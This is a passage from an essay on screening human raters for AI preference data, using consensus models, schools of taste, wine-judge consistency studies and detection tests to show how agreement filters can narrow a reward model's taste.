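$$D + \frac{1-D}{2} = \frac{1+D}{2}$$

A person with a competence of 0.8 is therefore right 90 percent of the time. If $M_{ij}$ is the share of questions on which persons $i$ and $j$ give matching answers, the model implies, apart from sampling error, that

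$$D_i D_j = 2M_{ij} - 1$$

One pair of people gives one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough. Three people give three equations with three unknowns. Suppose the first and second persons match on 82 percent of questions, and the third matches each of them on 70 percent. Then

$$D_1 D_2 = 0.64, \qquad D_1 D_3 = 0.40, \qquad D_2 D_3 = 0.40$$

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives $D_1^2 = 0.64$, so $D_1$ is 0.8. Then $D_2$ is also 0.8 and $D_3$ is 0.5. With more people there are more equations than unknowns, so the researcher looks for the competences that best fit all of them.

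But $D_1$ could also be −0.8, in which case the others are −0.8 and −0.5. A negative competence would mean that a person tends to give the wrong answer, and these three would be right only 10, 10 and 25 percent of the time. Romney and colleagues exclude this mirror-image pool by assuming that nobody's competence is below zero. For a more general version of the model, Batchelder and Romney (1988), in *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, proved that the answers can be recovered from the data only up to a complete reversal, with every yes turned into a no. They suggest choosing the version in which most people do better than chance, which is sensible but not something the data can establish.

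Once the researcher has the competences, she gives more weight to the answers of more competent people. If someone with a competence of 0.8 says that a statement is true, the odds are nine to one in favor. If someone with a competence of 0.5 says it is false, the odds are three to one against. Together, the two answers give odds of three to one that the statement is true, whereas a majority vote would be a tie.

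Romney and colleagues tried the model on a general knowledge test, where they could check the results. They gave 40 true-or-false questions to 41 students. The competences they estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the answer key, and the model recovered 39 of the 40 answers. It got one wrong because most students believed the star of the film *Spartacus* was named Burton. With only four students, two of them weak, it still recovered 37 answers.

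### What competence means

The model was built for questions like those about illness, where it measures how closely a person's answers match the group's shared beliefs, as one of the original examples shows. Weller had asked 24 people in a Guatemalan town to sort 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious. They agreed strongly, with an average estimated competence of 0.82, and the model assigned every disease to one group or the other with great confidence. Seventeen of the 24 said that polio, which is contagious, was not, so the model almost certainly classified it as not contagious. A local doctor who knew the correct answer would have agreed with fewer of her neighbors on that question, and this would have lowered her estimated competence.

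This suits the model's original purpose. Romney and colleagues wanted to know what the community believed, so competence means knowledge of the group's shared answers. For that purpose, the assumption that most people do better than chance is very weak, because the right answers are whatever most of the community believes. Kurvers and colleagues use nearly the same mathematics to find people who are right about cancer, where the assumption is a claim about the world and could be false.

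If a rater in a pool of MFA readers agrees closely with the others, that can be good evidence that the rater knows what MFA readers admire. This may be all a developer needs if it wants a model that writes for such readers. To conclude that the rater knows which stories are good, the developer also needs a reason to think that what MFA readers admire is good, and the readers' agreement with each other can't provide one.

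The cultural consensus model has one advantage over an ordinary agreement filter, which is that it can report that there are no shared answers to find. Weller also asked people in the same town which diseases needed hot medicines and which needed cold ones, a traditional distinction in the region. If everyone had been drawing on one set of answers, a single factor, competence, would have explained most of the pattern of agreement, and everyone would have had a positive score on it. Instead there were two factors of about equal size, and 11 of the 23 people had negative scores on the larger one. Romney and colleagues then dropped those 11 and tried again with the other 12, much as a developer might drop raters who disagree. The model still did not fit, and they concluded that the group had no coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold medicines. (Later versions of the model can look for several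 sets of answers.)

Romney and colleagues say that the model is for shared beliefs and that data on personal preferences need other models. They also suggest that its assumptions probably fail when the average correlation between people's answers is much below 0.3. ImageReward's hired raters would be at that limit, since their kappa of about 0.31 is the same as a correlation when both options are equally common. So it is unclear whether raters of that kind share one set of answers. A developer could run the same check on a rater pool, but only before filtering it for agreement. Romney and colleagues had kept the answers of the people who disagreed, which is how they could see that there was no consensus about hot and cold medicines.

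## How screening can favour one school of taste

Competent readers of English prose may not share one set of answers either. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 distinguished readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers hoped eventually to bring judges of admissions essays into closer agreement, but first they wanted to see how people grade without controls.

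The readers gave 94 percent of the papers at least seven of the nine possible grades, and they gave every paper at least five. This is partly because there were so many readers. If each of the 53 has a 5 percent chance of giving a paper a particular eccentric grade, there is a 93 percent chance that at least one will. The median correlation between two readers' grades, 0.31, is better evidence of how much they differed.

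The researchers then used factor analysis to look for groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together more than the papers' general merit could explain. They found five groups, which they called schools of thought. Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, lists the five factors as ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and flavor (roughly, the writer's personal style). Two readers may both read an original but badly spelled paper closely, yet the one who cares most about ideas will grade it higher than the one who cares most about mechanics.

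The schools accounted for only a modest part of the disagreement. More than half the variation in grades was random or peculiar to one reader. If typical readers shared about 31% of the variation, the schools could explain less than a fifth of it. The schools also didn't simply match the readers' professions. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, which would be strange if the lawyers, for example, had their own school. So a company that hires two lawyers and two editors can't assume that the two pairs will have different tastes.

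In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) analyzed 20 readers' grades for 38 essays. They found considerable general agreement, along with three weak groups that they thought might be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the five groups found in 1961, because that study had many more readers and papers.

### Two schools and one answer key

The groups that matter for screening are schools of taste, which are groups of competent raters whose preferences differ systematically. Suppose, for illustration, that half the candidates for a rating job belong to school A and half to school B, and that candidates match gold judgments written by their own school on 85 percent of pairs and those written by the other school on 60 percent. The higher figure is plausible for careful people with similar tastes, since the fifteen experts who compared paintings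 for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* repeated their own earlier choices on 78 to 93 percent of pairs.

School A writes the gold set, and the company uses the HPSv3 rule of 16 matches in 20. About 83 percent of A's candidates pass and about 5 percent of B's. The share of the pool that belongs to A is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.830}{0.5 \times 0.830 + 0.5 \times 0.051} \approx 0.94$$

If school B had written the gold set, the pool would be 94 percent B. The company would see the same pass rate either way, and the raters it hired would agree with one another equally well.

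The screened raters would also agree with each other more often than the candidates did before the test. If people in each school choose their own school's favorite 85 percent of the time, the two schools must favor the same item in about 64 percent of pairs. Two candidates picked at random would then agree on 66 percent of pairs, and two screened raters on 73 percent. The company might take this as a sign that the test had found more careful people, although everybody in this example was equally careful.

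The effect on a reward model is larger. In the 36 percent of pairs where the schools have opposite favorites, the unscreened candidates would split evenly, and a Bradley–Terry model would give neither item a score lead. The screened raters would choose A's favorite 81 percent of the time, giving it a lead of about 1.4, compared with about 1.7 for items that both schools favor. The reward model would therefore give a difference in taste almost as much weight as a difference in quality that everyone recognizes.

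The result depends on how far apart the schools are and how strict the test is. This table shows the share of the pool that belongs to the school that wrote the gold set, still assuming that school's candidates match 85 percent of the judgments.

| Other school's match rate | Pass mark 14 of 20 | Pass mark 16 of 20 | Pass mark 80 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 80% | 94% | over 99% |
| 0.70 | 62% | 78% | 98% |
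| 0.75 | 55% | 67% | 86% |

A longer test leaves less to luck, but here that makes the pool more one-sided.

### How the first choice carries forward

The company will eventually need new gold judgments, perhaps for a new product or because candidates have been sharing the old answers. Its experienced raters are the obvious people to write them. If 94 percent of those raters belong to A and the company picks twenty at random, about nineteen will belong to A, and the new gold set will favour A as the old one did.

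One school can come to dominate the pool without anyone intending it, even if it starts with only one more gold-set author than the other. Suppose five authors, three from A and two from B, decide each gold judgment by majority vote, and each votes for their own school's favorite 85 percent of the time. Just under half of A's candidates would pass, compared with 14 percent of B's, so A would make up 77 percent of the pool. Five new authors drawn from that pool would most likely be four from A and one from B, and their gold set would produce a pool that was 92 percent A.

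An agreement filter applied afterwards would tend to remove any remaining raters from B. In a pool of nineteen raters from A and one from B, each rater from A would agree with the others about 74 percent of the time on average, and the rater from B 57 percent. If the company drops everyone below 60 percent, it will drop the rater from B along with people who click at random.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a procedure in which senior experts write the standards and a largely separate group of experts labels the gold set for calibrating automated judges. When the labelers disagree about an item, a senior expert decides. If they keep disagreeing about a standard, the team may revise the standard's definition or rating scale. Revision is the right response to an ambiguous definition, but if the labelers belong to two schools, each revision may simply bring the definition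 closer to the taste of whoever settles the disputes.

### Finding several schools in the data

A developer can look for schools of taste with the test for shared answers in Romney and colleagues' cultural consensus model. The test starts with a table of how often each pair of raters agrees, corrected for chance, and extracts factors from it. Each factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the agreement that factor accounts for. If the first eigenvalue is several times the second, one set of answers explains most of the pattern. Researchers have commonly required a ratio of at least 3 to 1, and later work suggests a higher threshold.

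With ten raters from A and ten from B in the illustration, agreement corrected for chance is 0.49 within a school and 0.14 between schools. The two eigenvalues are

$$\lambda_1 = 10\,(0.49 + 0.14) = 6.3, \qquad \lambda_2 = 10\,(0.49 - 0.14) = 3.5$$

The ratio is only 1.8, and A's raters would have positive scores on the second factor and B's negative ones. With nineteen raters from A and one from B, the ratio would be about 21 to 1. Random noise in real data would lower both ratios, but a developer who tests only the screened pool would probably still conclude that everyone shares one set of answers.

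A low ratio shows that one set of answers is not enough. It doesn't show that there are two schools, because raters with twenty private tastes could also produce a low ratio. *Consensus Analysis for Populations With Latent Subgroups*, by Anders, Alario and Batchelder, presents software for the later versions of the model that allow several sets of answers. These versions assign each person to a group and estimate each group's answers at the same time.

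These models need many people to answer the same questions, but most raters see only a small part of a large dataset. Two raters who never judged the same pair provide no evidence about whether they agree. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) describes the standard theory as ineffective with sparse data. It proposes a version that also uses a neural network's representations of the items, so that answers about one item can help predict answers about similar ones.

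A simpler approach is to sort the raters into clusters. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measured agreement between each pair of annotators on the texts both had labeled, then used a standard algorithm to cluster those who agreed most. They took the majority label within each cluster, trained a model to predict each cluster's labels, and combined the predictions by another vote. Their data covered sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages.

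On fifteen datasets, they compared this with training on the majority label and with training a separate model for each annotator. They measured performance with macro F1, a score out of 100 that gives rare and common labels equal weight. Voting among cluster models beat training on the majority label on 11 of the 15 datasets, and voting among individual annotators' models also on 11. Clusters had a practical advantage over individual annotators because they had more data. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, one of the eleven annotators had supplied 46 percent of the labels and another only 4 percent, too little to train a good model.

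The largest gains over the majority label are less impressive than they look. They came from sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin and Mozambican Portuguese and from hate speech in English. The models trained on majority labels scored 23.5, 26.5 and 47.4 on these tasks, while a model that gave every text the most common label would score about 24, 27 and 48. The models trained on majority labels had apparently learned to give nearly the same answer every time, so almost any working method would have beaten them.

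These results also provide no evidence that the clusters were schools of taste. The algorithm always returns as many clusters as the researcher requests, and Belay and colleagues based the number on how many people had labeled each text, usually choosing three. They then scored the final predictions against the majority's labels. The experiment shows that separating annotators during training can help a model predict the majority's labels. A developer who wanted to preserve a minority's taste would need to score each cluster's model against that cluster's own judgments.

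### The consensus trap

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation from seven conferences, makes a broader argument against treating disagreement as error. It argues that developers manufacture "ground truth" through choices about whom to hire, what to ask and how to combine the answers. Developers select annotators for past accuracy, speed and low disagreement with others, then use statistical methods that treat any remaining disagreement as measurement error. Such methods treat a group with a different but coherent view as a group of bad annotators.

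They add that annotators in insecure jobs may give the answers they think the company wants, because they could lose work if they disagreed honestly. In the two-school illustration, a candidate from B who guessed what the gold set favoured could pass by imitating A. The company would then have hired someone from B without learning anything about B's taste.

The review is better evidence that this criticism is widespread than of how often screening removes good raters. About three quarters of the papers came from three conferences on human-computer interaction, cooperative work, and fairness and accountability. Search terms such as "epistemic justice" or "positionality" were enough to select a paper, which favours authors who already share the concern. Much of the research that Munir and colleagues discuss is about judgments such as whether a comment is hateful, where a person's own experience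 of the insult is plainly relevant. Screening out raters because they prefer slow stories would be the same statistical mistake, but that preference doesn't have the same claim to protection.

### Evidence from stories and images

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) made the most direct attempt to find schools among readers of fiction, in *The Reader is the Metric*. They combined five datasets, with 1,471 human and machine stories and 101 readers. For each story they measured 17 features, such as sentence length, variety of topics and changes in emotional tone. They then trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences, and the readers fell into two clusters according to which features their models relied on most.

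One cluster was mostly lay readers, whose preferences depended more on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. The other was mostly critics and professional writers, whose preferences depended more on themes, rhetorical variety and emotional changes. The researchers had not given the algorithm data on who was an expert.

The raters' expertise varied with the texts they read. Business students rated film synopses by a small language model and ordinary writers, while critics and writers rated stories from *The New Yorker* and machine-written stories with the same plots. The five datasets also used four different rating scales. Critics may therefore cluster together partly because they read the same stories. The differences between the datasets could have produced the pattern, although Marco and colleagues find it more convincing because it appears across such different datasets.

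In one dataset, literature students rated stories that all came from one prompt, which avoids some of this problem, and the students ended up in both clusters. But only ten students took part, and each rated about 13 stories, which is little data for estimating a person's taste from 17 features. The experiment with MFA writers and general readers is firmer evidence that groups can differ, because both groups judged the same kinds of passages under the same conditions.

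Research on images gives a better idea of how much disagreement is lasting taste. In *XPASS-Vis*, Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues (2026) had each person rate a total of about 650 paintings, fashion photographs and short landscape videos. Twelve items of each kind appeared twice. They removed 16 of 145 people for inconsistent, nearly constant or hasty answers, but nobody for disagreeing with the others. Among the remaining 129, agreement between people ranged from 0.19 to 0.24, on a scale where 1 means identical ratings. The correlation between a person's two ratings of the same item ranged from 0.57 to 0.59.

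If these figures were directly comparable, stable differences between people would account for about a third of the variation in ratings, more than what they had in common would. That estimate is probably too high, because the measure of agreement counts a severe rater and a generous one as disagreeing even when they rank the works identically. Some people may also have remembered their first rating, which would make them look more consistent than they were. Even so, people agreed with themselves much more than with one another, so carelessness can't explain most of their disagreement.

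These lasting differences could be purely individual, with each of the 129 people having their own taste. Hayashi and colleagues did not look for schools of taste, but they tested whether a model that had learned from ratings of one kind of work, such as art, could predict individual ratings of another, such as fashion. The best method's predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the actual ratings, about 60 percent of the correlation achieved when a model could learn from ratings of the second kind of work. Some of that success may come from qualities that nearly everyone likes.

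### Reasons to exclude a group

Some people who disagree with other raters are careless, and a company has no reason to protect their answers. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agreement filter removes those people or the ones with unusual opinions. They used two datasets in which other researchers had already identified spammers, people whose answers had failed several kinds of quality check. One contained judgments of harmful language by 123 people, 19 of them spammers. The other was a survey of 207 people, 40 of them spammers, about their experience of online work.

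Fleisig and colleagues ranked people with three common methods, including average kappa and MACE competence scores, and removed those with the lowest scores. On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than removing nobody, so at least half of the people each method removed were genuine, however many it removed. On the harmful-language data, kappa and MACE were more accurate than removing nobody only when they removed fewer than 10 percent of people. The researchers recommend removing fewer than 5 percent by these methods.

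The filters failed partly because they screen for random answers. Most spammers' answers were distributed much like everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat one answer. Someone who always gives the most common answer can agree with other people more often than a thoughtful person with an unusual opinion does. Neither dataset concerned creative work, but raters of stories can also save effort by repeating one answer.

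Raters who agree closely with each other can also be worse judges than the rest of the pool. Three raters who always choose the longer story would form the tightest cluster, and an algorithm that used only agreement might treat them as the clearest school. In the 1961 study, readers from every field agreed best with the English teachers, perhaps because the English teachers had more practice at grading and made fewer random errors. A developer needs evidence of competence beyond agreement before keeping a cluster in the pool.

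A company may also choose one school on purpose. A publisher that wants a model to draft thrillers has good reason to hire raters who like fast plots, just as a magazine may choose a house style. Hume thought such preferences blameless in a critic who does not condemn other kinds of writing. But the company is wrong to describe the result as what people prefer, or as good writing in general, if it has asked only people who like thrillers.

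Diederich's later work shows how several tastes can become one house style. He used the five factors to develop a scoring scale with eight criteria, each marked on five points, then weighted and added up. Readers who cared about ideas and readers who cared about mechanics now had to score both, and the weights determined whose concern counted more. Haswell had been among the critics who called the 1961 study reductive, but in 2014 he partly defended Diederich. Diederich had meant the scale as a common vocabulary to help teachers resolve differences, not as a way of giving each paper a single official score, though a developer's rubric can be used for either purpose.

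### Keeping several schools in the pool

Letting both schools contribute to one gold set works badly as a remedy, though it looks the simplest. If half the judgments come from A and half from B, every candidate's match rate becomes 72.5 percent, and about two thirds of each school fail. The table compares this rule with others, using the same illustrative match rates.

| Rule, with a pass mark of 16 in 20 | A's candidates who pass | B's candidates who pass | People who guess and pass |
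|---|---|---|---|
| Gold judgments from A only | 83% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Half from A, half from B | 32% | 32% | 0.6% |
| Only pairs on which the schools favor the same item | 83% | 83% | 0.6% |
| Separate gold sets; passing either is enough | 84% | 84% | 1.2% |

Using only pairs where the schools share a favorite is probably the best first test, because it keeps the schools in the same proportions as among the applicants. But it may reveal little about delicacy, as with any test made of clear pairs. Separate gold sets can include harder pairs and show which school a candidate resembles. Candidates who matched 60 percent of each set would pass at least one of the two tests only about 10 percent of the time. However, the developer first has to discover the schools by collecting judgments from an unscreened group and looking for clusters, and the test is still unfair to any school the developer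 has missed.

Quotas are an alternative and can be combined with either kind of test. Belay and colleagues describe an existing method called jury learning, which picks jurors from different groups and predicts their joint verdict on new examples. It relies on information such as age, race, education and politics, which is useful for questions about hate speech. But the results from the 1961 readers suggest that even profession can be a poor guide to which school a reader belongs to. A quota for literary taste would have to be based on the candidates' own choices.

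A quota also needs a fair test. If the company kept A's gold set but wanted equal numbers from each school, it would have to test about 16 candidates from B for every one from A. Real people's tastes vary within a school, so the few from B who passed would tend to be those whose tastes most resembled A's. The pool would have equal numbers from each school but still mostly express A's taste.

After hiring a mixed pool, the company has to avoid averaging out the differences between the schools. If it trains one reward model on everyone's choices, the pairs on which A and B disagree become near ties, and the writing model learns mainly to produce what both schools accept. That may be fine for business letters, but fiction could become bland. The company could instead train a reward model for each school and let users choose between them. One design that Belay and colleagues tested is close to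 this. A shared network reads the text and has a separate output for each cluster. They merged the outputs by vote, but a company could skip that step.

A company can report whose taste it used, whichever rule it chooses. Hayashi and colleagues published their annotators' ages, nationalities, education and interest in each kind of work, so readers can see that two thirds were Japanese, nearly a third were Chinese and few had formal training in art. For a screened pool, readers would also need to know who wrote the gold set, how many candidates failed, and how much people agreed before filtering.

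The company in the illustration could truthfully report that 44 percent of candidates passed and that the people it hired agreed on 73 percent of pairs. Nobody could tell from those figures that about 85 percent of the rejected candidates belonged to school B. To find that out, the company would have to keep the answers of the candidates it rejected.

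## Checks on a rater that need no one else's preferences

Everyone in the two-school illustration was equally careful, but the company couldn't see that because it compared every candidate with school A. It could instead ask each candidate the same question twice and compare her answers. It could also ask questions whose answers it already knows, such as which paragraph of a story somebody has rewritten, or which of two versions is the original. At least on their face, these checks don't depend on what other raters like.

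### Asking the same question twice

A repetition check tests whether a rater's judgments are stable. The company shows her a pair of stories, waits until she has probably forgotten them, and shows her the pair again without warning. It should also swap the stories' positions, so that someone who always clicks on the left-hand story contradicts herself every time. Someone who tosses a coin will contradict herself half the time. Even careful people sometimes contradict themselves, as the experts who compared paintings for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* did.

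The California State Fair's wine competition ran such a check on its judges for eight to ten years. The chief judge, Pucilowski (2019), describes the procedure in *Observations on Judging & Tasting Wines for 40+ Years*. Each year every judge received four test wines. Volunteers poured three glasses of each from a single bottle and placed them in random order among the other wines in the batch. The judges knew they were being tested, but not how.

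Robert Hodgson, a former judge who had taught statistics, designed the check. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) covers the years 2005 to 2008, when 65 to 70 judges took part annually. It reports that about 10 percent of judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group, while another 10 percent sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about the wines they disliked than about those they liked.

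Whole panels could be inconsistent too. Pucilowski recalls one that gave one glass of Chardonnay a double gold, which usually means a gold from every judge. The same panel gave the other two glasses from that bottle average scores of silver minus and bronze plus.

Nobody stayed in the most consistent 15 percent year after year, but Pucilowski is wrong to infer from this that there are no "Super Judges". A judge good enough to reach the top group in four years out of five would have only a 17 percent chance of doing so eight years running, and with four wines a year, luck can greatly affect the ranking. Pucilowski also reports, without giving figures, that judges in the bottom 15 percent tended to stay there. If that is right, an employer may find repetition more useful for deciding whom to exclude than whom to promote.

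A judge's score may change through no fault of her own. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) lists other reasons two ratings of the same wine can differ, including the taste of the previous wine, a tired palate, temperature, and time in an open glass. Some of these have equivalents in reading. For example, a slow story may seem slower right after a thriller. A second reading can also be better than the first, as Hume thought, so a rater who changes her mind may have noticed something she missed before. The company could ask her for a reason before counting the change against her.

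A check on a rater's consistency also has to use scores she gave alone, because matching scores after a discussion might show only that the panel persuaded her of the same thing twice. At the State Fair, each judge recorded one score in silence and another after the panel had talked. Pucilowski encouraged judges to change their scores after the discussion, and did not invite back those who stubbornly refused.

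Tasters in Australia appeared more consistent than those in California. For *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*, Gawell and Godden (2008) collected scores over 15 years from 571 people taking an advanced tasting course, three quarters of them winemakers. The tasters marked large batches of wines out of 20, without being told that some were duplicates. Most gave the duplicate a similar mark. First and second marks were significantly correlated for about two thirds of tasters with red wines, but for only half with whites. A significant correlation is an easier standard to meet than keeping three glasses within one medal group, which may explain much of the contrast with California.

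Gawell and Godden suggest that tasters scored reds more consistently because they could see the color, which tends to be deeper in wines with more flavor. If so, some of that consistency came from sight rather than taste. A person who scored red wines by color alone would do very well on a repetition check.

### Why consistency is not enough

Length can make a rater of fiction consistent, as color may have done for judges of red wine. A rater who always picks the longer of two texts will make the same choice on every repeat, whichever side the longer one appears on, without reading either. She will be more consistent than any of the experts who compared paintings.

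Caution also helps raters pass when they give scores instead of choosing. Pucilowski warns that a judge who gives only bronzes and silvers will never be far from the rest of the panel, and he regards this habit as the way to spot a poor judge. The same habit keeps her scores close to her own earlier ones.

This matters for the accreditation test that Hodgson and Cao (2013) proposed in *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*. A judge passes by giving similar awards to identical wines. "Similar" can mean the same award or a range of neighboring ones, on a scale from no award to gold. For each definition, Hodgson and Cao calculated how likely a judge was to pass by chance.

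A simplified version shows why the definition matters. Suppose a judge scores three glasses of each of four wines, giving each glass no award, bronze, silver or gold, and passes only if the three glasses of each wine get similar awards. The table gives the chance of passing for two judges who ignore the taste of the wine.

| What counts as similar | Picks any of the four awards at random | Picks bronze or silver at random |
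|---|---|---|
| The same award | about 1 in 65,000 | 0.4% |
| Within two neighboring awards | 1.4% | 100% |
| Within three neighboring awards | 27% | 100% |

The middle rule excludes nearly everyone who uses the whole scale at random. But it passes everyone who stays in the middle of the scale, and it often excludes honest judges. A judge who keeps 80 percent of test wines within two neighboring awards would do so for all four wines only 41 percent of the time.

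When Hodgson and Cao applied their test to a major wine competition, few judges passed, and many of those who failed had vast experience in the wine industry. Hodgson and Cao therefore question whether experts can judge consistently under competition conditions. Another standard for expertise is a weighted kappa of 0.7 between a judge's own scores, where weighting makes small differences count for less than large ones. Fewer than 30 percent of judges in two studies would count as expert by that standard. These results suggest that hiring on credentials alone doesn't ensure consistent judging, but they don't show that the few who passed had better taste than the rest.

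### Telling works apart as well

*Performance-based assessment of expertise* presents the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index as a way to identify experts where no gold standard exists. The index divides discrimination, how much a judge's scores differ between items, by inconsistency, how much they differ between repeats of the same item. Including discrimination helps account for cautious judges, who can appear consistent because they give every item a similar score.

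Suppose a rater scores $k$ stories $n$ times each. If $x_{ij}$ is her score for story $i$ on reading $j$, $\bar{x}_i$ is her average for that story and $\bar{x}$ is her overall average, then

$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\dfrac{n}{k-1}\sum_i (\bar{x}_i - \bar{x})^2}{\dfrac{1}{k(n-1)}\sum_i \sum_j (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_i)^2}$$

For example, two raters might each read three stories twice. The first gives them 2 and 3, 5 and 6, and 8 and 9. Her discrimination is 18 and her inconsistency is 0.5, so her index is 36. The second gives them 5 and 6, 6 and 5, and 6 and 6. Both raters change a story's score by at most a point between readings, but the second rater's discrimination is about 0.17 and her inconsistency is 0.33, so her index is 0.5. With many repeats, a rater who scores at random has an index near 1.

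Golf putting can test the index because each putt has a known target. When twelve experienced golfers putted from several distances, those with a higher index tended to finish closer to the target, with a rank correlation of 0.68. The index was calculated only from how far each ball rolled, not from where the target was. Ranking the golfers by how close they came to the group's average distances matched their accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.89. This is expected from Kurvers and colleagues' theorem when everyone is competent and aiming at the same thing. The index is more useful when people may be aiming at different things.

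The index did less well with flying. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in scenarios involving bad weather. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly, and flight experience made no difference. Geography students may know a lot about weather, but a careful person with a simple rule, such as "more cloud is worse", could also tell the scenarios apart and rate them the same way twice without knowing how to fly.

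A rater who scores every story by its number of words will give widely different scores to different stories, but the same score whenever she rates a story again. Her inconsistency is zero, so an index that divides by it is infinite. The index can identify raters who can't or won't tell stories apart, but it can't show what a rater is using to tell them apart.

It can still help a developer interpret disagreement. Bodington (2021), in *Rate the Raters*, correlated the ratings of each of 54 wine judges with those of the other judges, over 2,811 wines in a commercial competition. Most correlations were strong, but about 10 percent of the judges gave ratings that he could not distinguish from random ones. A judge who guesses would produce this result, and so might one whose taste had nothing in common with the panel's. Serving the same wine twice would distinguish the two, since only the judge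 with unusual taste would score it similarly both times.

### Finding something known to be there

In a detection test, the rater tries to find a difference that the tester introduced. The test measures sensitivity, which is part of what Hume meant by delicacy. The key and thong found in the cask showed that Sancho's kinsmen had passed an unplanned test of this kind.

The standard example in sensory science, the study of how people perceive food and drink, is the triangle test. The assessor gets three samples, two of them identical, and has to pick the odd one out. A guess is right one time in three. If an assessor really detects the difference with probability $d$ and otherwise guesses, her chance of being right is

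$$p = d + \frac{1-d}{3}$$

With twelve triangle tests and a pass mark of eight, someone who guesses passes about 2 percent of the time. Someone who detects half the differences passes 63 percent of the time, and someone who detects 80 percent of them nearly always passes. The tester knows which glass is different, so the answer key doesn't come from a panel of experts.

Sensory scientists use tests like this to choose the people they then train to describe products. The international standard for selecting such assessors, ISO 8586, includes checks for loss of taste or smell and tests of whether candidates can detect and rank differences. Wine competitions have adopted some of these methods. *South Lake Tahoe restaurateur judges state fair wine competition* (Lake Tahoe News, 2013) reports that prospective judges at the California State Fair had to pass a sensory exam run by the University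 of California, Davis, which also offered a class on the more common defects in wine. Pucilowski, whose competition later dropped the requirement, writes that the exam was meant to test consistency, not to establish who was a good judge.

To find out how much people like a product, sensory scientists generally recruit consumers rather than trained assessors. A separate standard, ISO 11136, gives guidance on these tests. A company testing yogurt may screen for people who eat yogurt, but it doesn't choose them for their palates. Training makes assessors unlike ordinary customers, so a panel that can detect a trace of bitterness is a poor guide to whether shoppers will mind it.

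AI developers usually ask the same person to notice what is in a work and to say how much they like it. Baidu, for example, asked its screened raters which image pleased them more. A food company judging the same images would probably have the screened panel look for distorted hands and ask a broader group which image they liked. The case for combining the jobs is that a reader who misses half of what is in a story may not be reacting to that story at all. Hume would have accepted this argument, since he wanted to know what pleases people who perceive well rather than what pleases the average customer.

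A detection test for fiction could be short. The company takes a story of twenty paragraphs, replaces one paragraph with another writer's, and asks the candidate where the voice changes. A guess succeeds 5 percent of the time. If passing requires finding the new paragraph in at least three of four stories, someone who guesses will pass about once in 2,000 attempts, much less often than on the HPSv3 test. Someone who finds it 80 percent of the time will pass 82 percent of the time. The company should not let the candidate compare the altered story with the original on screen, because then she would only have to match words.

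A good proofreader could pass without caring for fiction, and so could someone who has learned to recognize machine-written sentences. Some good readers would fail, because a person may be excellent at judging whether a novel's ending is earned but poor at noticing a borrowed paragraph. The company therefore has to plant the kinds of differences in the text that matter for the job, which may include a change in a character's motive as well as a change in style.

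### Choosing between an original and a damaged copy

In a third kind of check, the rater compares a respected work with a version that somebody has made worse on purpose. This requires the rater to prefer one of them, whereas a rater can detect a difference without preferring either.

Allan Abbott and M. R. Trabue published an early test of this kind in 1921, in *A Measure of Ability to Judge Poetry*. Each exercise contained a passage by an established poet and three altered versions. One made the feeling sentimental, another made the imagery prosaic, and the last spoiled the meter. Students chose the version they thought best as poetry. Younger pupils often preferred an altered version, and scores rose with education.

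Wrong answers on such a test can come from inattention or from a consistent taste. A pupil who notices nothing and guesses will pick the original a quarter of the time. A pupil who loves sentiment will pick the sentimental version nearly every time and score close to zero, although she is clearly sensitive enough to find the same quality in each poem. An ordinary score ranks her below the guesser. Counting how often she picks each kind of alteration would be more informative.

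For pictures, the best-known example is the Visual Aesthetic Sensitivity Test, which the painter Karl Otto Götz, the psychologist Hans Eysenck and their colleagues introduced in 1979. Götz drew pairs of abstract designs, each with a balanced design and a copy with faults in its composition. People taking the test say which design is more harmonious, not which they like better. The researchers took the correct answers from eight artists and used pairs on which all eight agreed.

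That last step makes the test less independent than it appears. Götz knew which design he had altered, but his only evidence that the alteration made it worse was the artists' agreement. The result is a gold set of clear pairs, with the usual drawback that what counts as clear may reflect one profession's shared taste.

Corradi, Chuquichambi and colleagues (2020), in *A new conception of visual aesthetic sensitivity*, object to the whole idea behind the test. They point to problems with its measurement properties, and argue that these are hard to repair because they come from treating sensitivity as the ability to judge by an external standard of merit. They propose to define sensitivity as how strongly a feature of an image affects a particular person's liking for it. In simplified form, person $i$'s liking for image $j$ is

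$$L_{ij} = a_i + b_i f_j + e_{ij}$$

where $f_j$ is the amount of the feature, such as symmetry, $a_i$ is how much the person likes images in general, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever the feature doesn't explain. The slope $b_i$ is the person's sensitivity to that feature. Someone who loves symmetry has a large positive slope, someone who dislikes it has a large negative one, and someone who doesn't care has a slope near zero.

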